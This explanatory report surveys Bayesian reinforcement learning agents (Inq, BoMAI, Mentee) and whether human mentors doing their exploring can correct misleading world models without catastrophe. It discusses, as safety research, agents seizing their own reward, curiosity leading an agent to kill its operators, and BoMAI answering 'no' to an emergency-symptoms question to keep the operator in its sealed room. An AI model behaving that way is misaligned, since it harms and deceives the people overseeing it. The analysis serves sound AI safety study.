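# Human mentors as explorers in Bayesian reinforcement learning agents: does deferring by expected information gain correct misleading world models safely?

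## Why would a learning agent let a human do its exploring?

Mentor-guided exploration is an idea from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program must try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, and some of them do irreparable damage. Between 2019 and 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors developed a way for the program to leave this exploration to a human. The more the program expects to learn, the more often a human mentor chooses the actions while it watches.

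### Actions, rewards and world models

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent picks an action from a finite list at each timestep, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. The agent looks for a policy with high expected reward, usually discounted so that a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives.

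The attraction is generality. As Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, lay it out, one constructs a reward signal that expresses satisfaction with the agent, designs an algorithm that learns to maximize expected reward, and makes sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else would. If that last condition holds, the same algorithm could do any task at all. (It may well not hold. A powerful enough agent could seize control of its own reward, and much of their paper is about preventing that.)

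The agents in this line of work are Bayesian. Each begins with a set of world models, possibly infinite but countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the next action. The process that in fact produces the observations and rewards is the true environment, written μ. Every world model ν has a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight:

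w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ρ) · ρ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions in h as given, and the sum runs over all the world models ρ in the set. Models gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted. In the literature, such an agent's "beliefs" are only these weights.

A hypothesis outside the agent's set can never gain weight, so the theory assumes prior support, which means that the agent gives nonzero prior weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which it also has to learn. The safest way to meet this assumption is to include every hypothesis that a computer program could simulate, but nobody could run the resulting agent. Cohen and colleagues admit that theirs would have to simulate the entire world, alongside many other candidate worlds. The main results are therefore theorems about idealized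 agents.

### How a false belief survives

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best by its current beliefs, and explores when it takes a different action in order to exploit better later. A Bayesian agent can't skip exploring and rely on Bayes' rule alone to correct its beliefs, as the example of a commute shows.

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by the main road or the back road, and gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The commuter knows that the chance of arriving on time by the main road is 0.5, but has two world models for the back road. The chance is 0.2 under the "jam" model and 0.9 under the "clear" model, which is the true one. The commuter starts with a weight of 0.7 on jam and 0.3 on clear.

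A single punctual trip by the back road would raise the clear model's weight from 0.3 to about 0.66. The agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the outcome, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for jam and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for clear, then divides by the total, 0.41. A trip by the main road would leave the weights unchanged, whatever the outcome, because both models gave that outcome the same probability, which cancels in the division.

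Now suppose the commuter plans only for today's trip. The back road's expected value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, which is worse than 0.5, so the commuter takes the main road. The weights are the same tomorrow, so the commuter makes the same choice and can keep making it indefinitely. The commuter's predictions about the main road are good throughout. They have on-policy accuracy, meaning they are correct about the results of the actions actually taken, but this doesn't imply that predictions about other actions are correct. The jam model is a misleading world model, one whose false predictions (above all of reward) change what the agent does. Here they keep the commuter off the back road, where driving is the only way to discover that they are false.

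The figure of 0.41 is the Bayes mixture, the average of the two models' predictions according to their weights. A planner can instead choose the world model with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and plan as if it were true. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both methods choose the main road. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the mixture gives the back road 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.515, just enough to make it worth taking, so the mixture planner finds out the truth by accident. The MAP planner still uses 0.2 and stays on the main road. The MAP planner is therefore easier to mislead, at least in this example, though both can be misled.

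A far-sighted Bayesian agent does explore of its own accord, up to a point. It has the same reason as a commuter who plans years ahead and tests a back road, since a good result would help every day from then on. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of where this exploration stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown timestep and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a weight of 1/2 on the hypothesis that the change never comes. Each step's reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. At the outset, trying action 1 once is worthwhile because the expected reward (as a discounted average) is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

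But suppose the agent tries action 1 at timestep 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "never" is now 102/103. The agent expects at most about 0.455 from another try, so it goes back to getting 1/2 and has no reason to try action 1 again. If the change comes at timestep 5,000, the agent won't notice.

An agent that gives up on exploration isn't making a mistake by its own standards. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that plans optimally with a mixture over all computable world models, can also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues think this is quite reasonable behaviour because of what happens to agents that keep exploring.

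### Traps

The commuter might also have a third route, straight across a frozen lake. Driving onto the ice would show whether it holds, just as driving the back road would show whether it is clear. But a commuter who falls through the ice can't update some weights and take the main road the next morning. The lake is a trap, a situation that no later action can undo.

Repetition makes this much worse. If each crossing carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the commuter has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 crossings, less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500, and zero chance of surviving an endless series.

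Endless repetition sounds like a silly thing to ask of an agent, but the strongest performance guarantees do ask for it. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable, whichever computable environment it is in. Such an agent can never write off the lake for good, because there is always some computable environment that behaves just like the real one up to the next crossing and then pays full reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues prove that any asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", by which they mean that destruction is no longer within its reach. (The proof assumes that the true environment contains no real path to near-perfect reward for ever.)

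Asymptotic optimality also does not account for this loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. No policy does well from the bottom of a lake, so an agent trapped there is finally acting optimally by this standard, as Cohen and colleagues observe of traps in general.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that from every state the agent can reach every other state with probability 1 if it follows a suitable policy. The commuter can then always get the car out of the lake eventually. Mistakes only waste time, so an agent may as well try everything. The assumption is harmless for a video game that restarts, but not for an environment with traps. Cohen and colleagues compare methods that assume ergodicity with methods that assume noise follows a bell curve. The latter often do only slightly worse when the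 noise doesn't follow one, but a method that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in an environment with traps, because its designers assumed the agent could recover from any mistake.

That leaves a choice between an agent that stops testing its beliefs and one that eventually runs a fatal test. One of the paper's authors recalls facing this problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

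### A mentor in place of curiosity

Parents let young children risk minor injuries while trying to protect them from catastrophic ones, and a human mentor could do the same for an artificial agent. When the agent explores, the mentor chooses its actions. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy that looks best by its own beliefs. The agent is more likely to hand over to the mentor, or defer, when the expected information gain is higher. This gain is how far the agent expects its posterior to move if it explores now.

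In the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen writes that exploration isn't safe and advises: "Have a person or some trusted entity do it for you." A reader of his earlier post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), had asked why the system doesn't explore automatically. Cohen answered that the cleverer exploration policies he had considered suffer from insatiable curiosity. He said an agent with such a policy would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

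Three agents matter in this report. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to handle environments where the same state never recurs, such as a conversation. BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, first appeared in 2019, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes it most fully. It runs in a sealed room, maximizes only the current episode's reward, and plans with the MAP model. Cohen and colleagues introduced Mentee in 2020 alongside their theorem about destruction. It has no episodes and plans with the Bayes mixture.

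Inq explores by itself, without a mentor, and is one of the asymptotically optimal agents that the destruction theorem covers. BoMAI and Mentee use a similar schedule, in which more expected information means more exploration, to decide when to call the mentor. BoMAI also interacts with a second human, the operator, who sits in the room, reads its output and gives the rewards, but does none of the exploring.

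The case for the mentor comes down to a claim in two parts:

- **Correction.** Misleading world models do not last, because the mentor's exploration eventually puts their false predictions to the test.
- **Safety.** Exploration stays safe throughout, because a trusted human picks every exploratory action.

The idea that exploration corrects misleading models comes up briefly in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Cohen noted that a model's predictions about actions the agent never takes don't get tested. A commenter replied that a bad model might survive by predicting low rewards for such actions, but that if it is also wrong about what happens during exploration, it "will eventually get tested". This claim covers only models that are wrong about exploration, though it is easy to misread as covering every misleading model.

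Cohen and colleagues write that BoMAI side-steps the safe exploration problem by asking for help about how to explore. They are more guarded in the Mentee paper, where they say that the exploration is safe but that nothing guarantees the safety of the agent as a whole, since poor generalization could still lead it to destruction while it exploits. Even the safety of the exploration depends on finding a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster one is worried about.

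The two halves also conflict. The agent has a mentor so that nobody drives onto the lake, but this means the agent never observes what happens there. And if the mentor also happens to dislike the back road, the jam model keeps all of its weight.

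## How does the inquisitive agent decide when to explore, and why is that dangerous?

Inq has no mentor, so it must decide for itself when to explore. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to its Bayes mixture. At every timestep, though, it also calculates how much it can expect to learn by doing something else, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. This exploration leads to very strong performance in the long run, but it can also lead Inq into danger, as in the frozen lake example.

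### How much is there to learn?

An agent's beliefs are its weights, so it has learned something if the weights have moved. Inq measures the movement with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the history h grows by a further stretch h′, the information gain is

IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′) · log [ w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ]

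where the sum runs over all the world models ν. The gain is zero if the weights end up where they started and positive otherwise.

If the commuter gives the jam model a weight of 0.7 and the clear model 0.3, a punctual trip by the back road moves the weights to about 0.34 and 0.66, an information gain of 0.273 (using natural logarithms). A late trip moves them to about 0.95 and 0.05, a gain of 0.199. The mixture gives a punctual trip a probability of 0.41, so the expected gain is 0.41 × 0.273 + 0.59 × 0.199, or about 0.229. The expected gain from the main road is zero, however random the outcome, because both models assign the same probabilities to its outcomes.

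In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an earlier design, an agent that ignores reward and tries only to explore its world completely. He explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that this agent works only in deterministic environments. Otherwise, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

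The replacement was KL-KSA, a knowledge-seeking agent that chooses its actions to gather as much information as possible about which environment it is in. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which the commuter on the main road never manages. But KL-KSA ignores reward, so it would keep exploring indefinitely. Inq explores in the same way, but only some of the time.

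### Expeditions

Some things take several steps to find out. Inq therefore considers what Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An m-step expedition is a complete plan for m timesteps, with an action ready for every way the observations might turn out. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain V, and takes that expedition's next action with probability

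ρ = min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V }

Here η is a constant the designer chooses. The term η · V makes the agent inquisitive, because the probability falls to zero as the expected gain does. The other term caps the probability at 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three, so that the probabilities of all the expeditions don't add up to more than 1. The agent exploits with the remaining probability.

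With η set to 1, the commuter's best one-step expedition is a trip by the back road, which has a probability of 0.229. The longer expeditions also begin with the back road, and their probabilities are all at their ceilings, adding another 0.145 in total. Inq would therefore take the back road on the first morning with a probability of about 37 per cent.

Inq makes a new random draw at every timestep to decide whether to explore, so it completes a three-step expedition only if it decides to explore in that way three times in a row. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent were locked into long expeditions, the value of its policy would plummet infinitely often.

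Drawing again creates a new problem. Suppose the most informative two-day trip is to drive to a distant village today and try the mountain road beyond it tomorrow. When the agent wakes up in the village, it works out a new two-day trip, which may begin with a drive in another direction. If the agent considered only new plans, it could keep starting expeditions forever with no chance of finishing one.

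Inq can therefore still choose old expeditions. For every length m, it considers the expedition that would begin now, the one that began a timestep ago, and so on back to m − 1 timesteps ago. An old expedition keeps the probability it had when it began. If that probability was p, Inq follows the whole expedition with probability at least p^m.

The chance of drawing a given five-step expedition is at most 1/150 each time, so the chance of drawing the same one five times in a row is at most about 1 in 76 billion. The proof of Inq's performance requires only that this chance be above zero.

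### Optimal in the end, or on average

Inq meets a standard from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which is based on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best possible policy from the same position. Value here means expected discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

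Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. One such environment has two actions, up, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and down, which always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down, by some timestep T, because each run pulls its value well below 1/2.

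Another environment is identical up to T, but in it, choosing down enough times in a row after T makes down give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never does this, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and gets only 1/2, although always choosing down would be worth at least 3/4.

This argument may not apply to an agent that acts at random, because it might never reach a time T after which it certainly won't make the run. Its probability of exploring can fall towards zero while it still explores infinitely often.

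Random choice isn't enough by itself, however. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that draws one world model at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. They proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero, but this doesn't imply that the gap itself shrinks to zero with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues class the agent as weakly but not strongly optimal. Before Inq, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that behave randomly.

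Inq's theorem is that the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. It assumes that the true environment μ is in the agent's set with a prior weight above zero, and that the agent has a bounded horizon, which means it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. For example, if an agent counts each step's reward at nine tenths of the one before, the next 44 timesteps always carry 99 per cent of the weight, however long the agent has run.

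An agent whose horizon keeps growing might come to care about distant consequences faster than it can learn to predict them. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no such agent can be strongly optimal in this setting. Even with a bounded horizon, no computable agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is computable only with a smaller set of world models, such as a finite one.

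### Why the curiosity runs out

If Inq explored at a steady rate forever, it would never become optimal, because exploring reduces its reward. The proof that its exploration slows down uses the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start. An agent can't expect to gain more information than this over its whole life. For the commuter's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is about 0.61, and the first trip by the back road is expected to use up 0.23 of it.

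With infinitely many world models, the entropy can be infinite, so Cohen and colleagues choose a prior that keeps it finite. Each model's weight shrinks with the length of the shortest program that computes it, slightly faster than is usual in this literature.

Suppose that the probability of starting some m-step expedition exceeded a fixed positive number p infinitely often. Inq would then complete that expedition infinitely often, since each attempt has at least a fixed chance of success. Each completed expedition would have an expected information gain of at least p/η, because Inq would otherwise have given it a lower probability. The total expected gain would then be infinite, which is impossible if the entropy is finite. The probability of every expedition must therefore fall to zero.

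The agent makes these calculations with its own mixture, while the observations come from the true environment. If a nonnegative quantity has an expected value of at most X under the mixture, its expected value under the true environment is at most X/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight on the truth. So for expeditions of length m, the expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all timesteps is at most m · η · entropy / w(μ). For the commuter's one-step expeditions, this bound is about 2.04, so their probability can reach 0.229 or more on at most about 39 mornings on average. The bound is weaker when w(μ) is smaller.

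Inq is optimal because the expeditions it draws are the most informative ones. Once even the most informative m-step expedition would yield almost no information, so would every other m-step plan. With probability 1, the weight on the true environment doesn't fall to zero, so if the mixture were still seriously wrong about some plan, carrying out that plan would be informative. Inq's predictions therefore become accurate for every plan of any fixed length, including plans it won't follow. It can then choose the best plan, and by this stage it explores so rarely that exploring barely reduces its reward.

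### Why not just explore less and less often?

A simpler agent could explore at timestep t with probability 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, this agent also explores infinitely often while its exploration probability falls to zero. It would do well in a small world where the same few situations recur.

In a general environment, the agent may miss rare opportunities. Suppose an opportunity appears only at timesteps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those timesteps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. It has about a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at any of them, and if it hasn't done so in the first thousand or so timesteps, it almost certainly never will. Making the exploration probability decline more slowly would help with this opportunity, but Cohen and colleagues note that the agent might still miss even rarer events.

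The 1/t agent also struggles to discover anything that takes two exploratory steps in a row. Its chance of exploring twice in a row is roughly 1/t², and these chances add up to a finite number, so after some point it never does so again. Inq avoids both problems because its probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, not on the timestep. If its world models make different predictions about the opportunity at timestep 1,048,576, the expected gain and the chance of exploring both rise at that timestep.

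### Grid-world tests

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq in 10×10 and 20×20 grid-worlds, where an agent moves from square to square looking for reward. Each grid has a single dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent enters its square. They set η to 1 and averaged the results over 50 simulations. They compared Inq with the Thompson sampling agent and BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain passes a threshold that falls over time. Both of these other agents are weakly optimal in theory.

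On the small grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On the large one, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think the Thompson sampling agent did worse because it often draws a world model in which the dispenser is too far away for it to plan a route there, and then it wanders at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to head for squares they haven't visited.

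The tests are modest evidence. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, which also limited Inq to short expeditions, and exploring a grid well only requires visiting new squares. Inq didn't outperform BayesExp, so the tests don't suggest that strong optimality has a practical advantage over weak optimality. The grid also had no traps, so exploring could waste an agent's time but couldn't kill it. When Cohen and colleagues later scattered traps across a 10×10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into one.

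### Curiosity and the lake

Inq would fall through the ice because it ignores the harm of drowning when it decides whether to explore. Suppose the commuter gives equal weight to a model in which the ice holds and one in which it breaks. One crossing would reveal which model is right, so its expected information gain is about 0.693, three times that of the back road. Driving onto the lake is therefore the best one-step expedition, and Inq gives it a probability of 1/2, the maximum allowed.

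Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed that KL-KSA, a pure knowledge-seeker, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It avoids them because it could learn nothing more once trapped, which can delay a dangerous action without preventing it. For a commuter with two days to spend, trying the lake first and then the back road (if still alive) has an expected gain of about 0.81, while the reverse order has an expected gain of about 0.92. The best two-day expedition therefore still includes the lake, but on the second day. Inq always has some chance of choosing a short expedition, and the expected gain of a short expedition ignores anything the agent could have learned later.

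One safe crossing would settle the question if the agent had only two models, but its set contains every computable environment, so the question is never settled. This is the main idea behind the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020, which covers every strongly optimal agent, however it explores.

Suppose such an agent crosses the lake nine times and then never again. It would behave the same way in an otherwise identical computable environment where the tenth crossing brings full reward forever. Every day there, it would choose a course of action worth less than the 1 it could get by crossing, and this gap would never close, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must therefore make a tenth crossing and, by the same argument, an eleventh. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and it holds for any computable plan, of any length, in any recognizable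 situation that keeps recurring.

The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is any set of complete, infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's actual history is in that set. An event is accessible infinitely often if there is a computable plan, a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and a fixed probability above zero, such that following the plan for a fixed number of steps from that situation causes the event with at least that probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. If an event stays accessible, the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often, with at least the same fixed chance of causing the event each time, so the event, even a disastrous one, eventually happens with probability 1.

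The result about destruction and incapacitation is the case where the event is "the agent is destroyed". Weakly optimal agents do only slightly better. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer take up a lasting share of the timesteps.

### Does the conclusion depend on there being no heaven?

The argument about the tenth crossing depends on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, which states that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill most of its horizon.

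The commute satisfies this assumption because even the back road gets the commuter to work on time only nine days in ten. If the back road were always on time, the assumption would fail. The imaginary heaven beyond the lake would then be no better than taking the back road, and a strongly optimal agent could leave the lake unexplored.

Designers could try to exploit this by giving the agent full reward whatever it does. An agent that recognized the setup could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues remark that doing so would basically amount to freezing its policy. It wouldn't help with Inq anyway, because, according to the paper, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all satisfy the Try Everything lemma whether or not a heaven is within reach. The assumption leaves a loophole only for an agent that nobody has designed yet, and near-perfect reward forever is unrealistic for most tasks worth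 giving to an agent.

### What counts as incapacitated?

"Incapacitated" is a more doubtful word, because the theorem proves only that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. Their claim is about advanced agents in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, which would lose a great many other abilities if they lost every route to destruction. They point out that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction, as mental hospitals know.

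This is plausible for an agent that is free to act anywhere in the world, but it doesn't follow from the definition. If the lake is the only danger and the town fences it off, the commuter's destruction becomes inaccessible, and the commuter still gets to work.

The definition also requires a fixed probability, which leads to odder results. Suppose the ice has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at the first crossing, but the driver improves with practice and the chance halves each time. The total risk over an endless series of crossings is then less than 2 per cent. The chance eventually falls below any fixed level, so the definition counts destruction as inaccessible and the driver as incapacitated, even though the driver has only become better at crossing ice.

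Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, but they note that such a narrowly defined event might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons unrelated to real incapacity. One of their suggestions is to count an agent as destroyed if the reader, shown its history at a computer terminal, would almost certainly agree that it was.

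The theorem also applies to events that harm other people, such as the agent killing its operators. A strongly optimal agent will either kill them or become unable to, and the operators want the second outcome. The theorem doesn't establish which will happen, or when. An agent that completes a given five-step expedition once in 76 billion attempts might take a very long time to find a disaster that needs five steps.

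I don't think these gaps justify keeping strong optimality as a goal, because they don't help an agent that repeatedly faces ordinary dangers.

### Giving up on optimality

Requiring low regret, a stricter standard, would make matters worse. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a perfectly informed policy that has been running since the beginning, so early disasters count toward it. Leike and colleagues could prove that Thompson sampling keeps regret under control only by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, which rules out cases like the lake.

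Cohen and colleagues instead lowered the standard. An agent that only has to do as well as some competent person doesn't need to try everything, because most of what it leaves untried is irrelevant to that goal. The person can also act as a mentor and do the exploring, in which case the mentor's choice of what to do replaces the most informative expedition. At the time, the researchers knew of no stronger guarantee for general environments that didn't also doom the agent.

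The agent loses something in the exchange, since Inq's accuracy about every possible plan came from drawing the most informative expeditions for itself.

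## How does the boxed myopic agent decide when to call the mentor?

Inq ranks every expedition it could go on, but BoMAI's only alternative to its own plan is to let the mentor take over for an episode. BoMAI can't tell the mentor what to try, so it decides only when to call, by estimating how much it would learn from watching.

### Two people and a sealed room

At each timestep, BoMAI's action is a text string of limited length, shown to the operator on a screen. The operator types a reply, which becomes the agent's observation, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that scores how promising a research agenda is. Cohen and colleagues stress that the operator is there to widen the range of tasks, not to make the system safer.

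In the 2019 version of the design, Cohen and colleagues call the mentor the "explorer" and put her in a separate sealed room, which she can leave only when the operator leaves his. When BoMAI explores, the system alerts her, and she writes its text for the rest of the episode while able to see the full history.

In the theory, the operator is part of the environment, so the world models have to predict what he will type and what scores he will give, whereas the mentor is a policy, a source of actions. If she writes a brilliant proposal and the operator gives it 0, BoMAI learns that such proposals earn 0.

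No information can leave the operator's room while the door is closed. An episode lasts a set number of timesteps, but the operator can end it early by pressing a button to open the door. The system then finishes the episode before the door opens, with a reward of 0 and a blank observation for every timestep left. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door locks again. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, so by the time anything it has printed can affect the outside world, every reward it is trying to maximize is already fixed. (Whether its world model reflects this fact is a separate question.)

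The zero rewards limit what BoMAI can be used for. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms needs emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room and BoMAI would lose the rest of the episode's reward. Cohen accepted the point and said that the operator must be able to score the task without leaving. The commenter later suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward at any time, which would remove the incentive to keep him in the room. Cohen agreed that one reward could end the episode.

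### One episode in order

Each episode goes as follows:

1. BoMAI finds its MAP model and works out which policy would earn the most total reward over the episode if that model were true. This is its exploiting policy, π*.
2. It calculates the expected information gain, IG, from letting the mentor control the whole episode.
3. It makes one random draw, and explores with probability min{1, η · IG}, where the designer sets η, as for Inq.
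4. Either the mentor or π* then chooses every action until the episode ends.
5. BoMAI updates its weights on the results, and the next episode begins with a fresh search for the MAP model.

BoMAI plans as if one world model were certain, but it uses the whole Bayes mixture to decide whether to call the mentor, because an agent certain of one world model would never expect to learn anything about the world. BoMAI can therefore call the mentor over a doubt that is too small to change its plan.

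It also means that BoMAI never deliberately tests its world models while it exploits, though it may still learn something by accident. Unlike a far-sighted planner, it plans only to the end of the episode, and it treats its most probable model as true, so it has no reason to compare that model with others.

Because BoMAI makes only one draw per episode, the mentor can finish anything that fits inside an episode, whereas Inq needed the same random draw to come up at every step of an expedition. But BoMAI can't call the mentor partway through an episode. If something strange happens at the second timestep of an exploiting episode, π* still chooses every action until the end.

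### A mentor who chooses the undervalued action

Suppose that each episode lasts one timestep and that BoMAI can print one of two texts, A or B. In both of its world models, B earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A has a 0.9 chance of earning 1 in the true model and a 0.1 chance in the false one. BoMAI starts with a weight of 0.2 on the true model and 0.8 on the false one. It already knows that the mentor always chooses A.

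On its own, BoMAI prints B because its MAP model is the false one, under which A is worth only 0.1. A planner that used the mixture would estimate A's value at 0.26 and also choose B. Printing B doesn't change the weights, no matter how many times BoMAI does it.

If the mentor takes over, she prints A, and the result changes the weights. If A earns 1, Bayes' rule raises the true model's weight from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. The information gain, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 × log(0.69/0.2) + 0.31 × log(0.31/0.8), or about 0.566. If A earns 0, the true model's weight drops to about 0.03 and the information gain is about 0.136.

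BoMAI has to decide before it knows which of these will happen, so it averages them using its mixture, under which A has a 0.26 chance of earning 1. The expected gain is 0.26 × 0.566 + 0.74 × 0.136, or about 0.25. With η set to 1, BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability of about one in four. The weights don't change while BoMAI keeps printing B, so this probability doesn't shrink, and BoMAI has about a 94 per cent chance of calling her at least once in the first ten episodes.

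The table shows how BoMAI stands before it first calls her and after each possible result.

| | Weight on the true model | BoMAI's own choice | Chance of calling the mentor (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 0.20 | B | 0.25 |
| After A earns 1 | 0.69 | A | 0.32 |
| After A earns 0 | 0.03 | B | 0.05 |

A actually earns 1 nine times in ten, so the first call will probably make the true model the MAP model, and BoMAI will start printing A on its own. At first, a single 0 could reverse this change. If A earned 0 the next time BoMAI or the mentor printed it, the weights would return to 0.2 and 0.8, and BoMAI would go back to B.

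After an unlucky first call, the mentor can still correct the false model in this example, but she is much less likely to get the chance soon. BoMAI becomes more confident that A is bad, expects to learn less from the mentor, and waits about 22 episodes on average before calling her again. If A earns 1 on that second call, the true model's weight only returns to 0.2, so BoMAI needs one more success before it changes its mind.

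In the middle row of the table, BoMAI has begun to make the right choice, yet it is more likely to call the mentor than it was at the start. It is now less certain about A, so it expects to learn more from seeing A again. But it could learn the same thing by exploiting, because it would then print A itself. The rule counts everything BoMAI expects to learn from a mentored episode and doesn't subtract what it would learn by exploiting, so BoMAI sometimes calls the mentor for no benefit.

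### Learning about the mentor as well

In the example, BoMAI already knew what the mentor would do. Usually it doesn't, and it can't estimate what it would learn from watching her unless it can guess which actions she will take. It therefore keeps a second set of hypotheses, about her policy, and gives each of them a weight too. The weight on a pair, made up of a world model ν and a mentor policy π, is the product of the two separate weights:

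w(ν, π) = w(ν) · w(π)

BoMAI measures the information gain over these pairs:

IG = E [ Σ w(ν, π | after) · log ( w(ν, π | after) / w(ν, π | before) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair. "Before" and "after" refer to the start and end of the episode, and E is the average over every way a mentored episode might go, according to BoMAI's mixture over worlds and mentors. Because the weights multiply and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the gain splits into a part about the world and a part about the mentor.

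Suppose BoMAI gives equal weight to a mentor who always prints A and one who always prints B. One mentored episode will show which she is, an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69. It also has an even chance of showing BoMAI the result of printing A, which adds half of 0.25 to the expected gain. The total is about 0.82, so BoMAI now calls her in about four episodes out of five.

If she turns out to print B, the expected gain falls to zero. BoMAI will never call her again, and the false model keeps its weight of 0.8.

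The information gain about the mentor matters most when BoMAI is confident but wrong about what she will do. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure she always prints B, when she always prints A. If BoMAI counted only what it expects to learn about the world, it would call her about once in 400 episodes, because it expects her to do something uninformative. If it also counts what it expects to learn about her, it calls her about once in 17. After the first call, it knows that she prints A, and its only remaining reason to call her is to learn about the world.

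The part of the expected information gain about the mentor may only make learning faster. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI learns to predict the results of the mentor's actions using only the part about the world. They can drop the part about the mentor because it is never negative. Counting it can also waste the mentor's time. If she begins every message with either "Dear" or "Hello", BoMAI will use some of her time to find out which, even if the operator doesn't care.

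BoMAI updates its world models after every episode, because every episode shows how the environment responds to some action. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only after exploratory episodes, because she doesn't act in the others. The weight of each policy the mentor might be following is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to each action she took. BoMAI therefore has to record which episodes were exploratory.

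Without that record, BoMAI could end up never calling the mentor. If it started with equal weights on the two kinds of mentor and mistook its own first B for hers, it would rule out the kind that prints A and expect to learn nothing from calling her.

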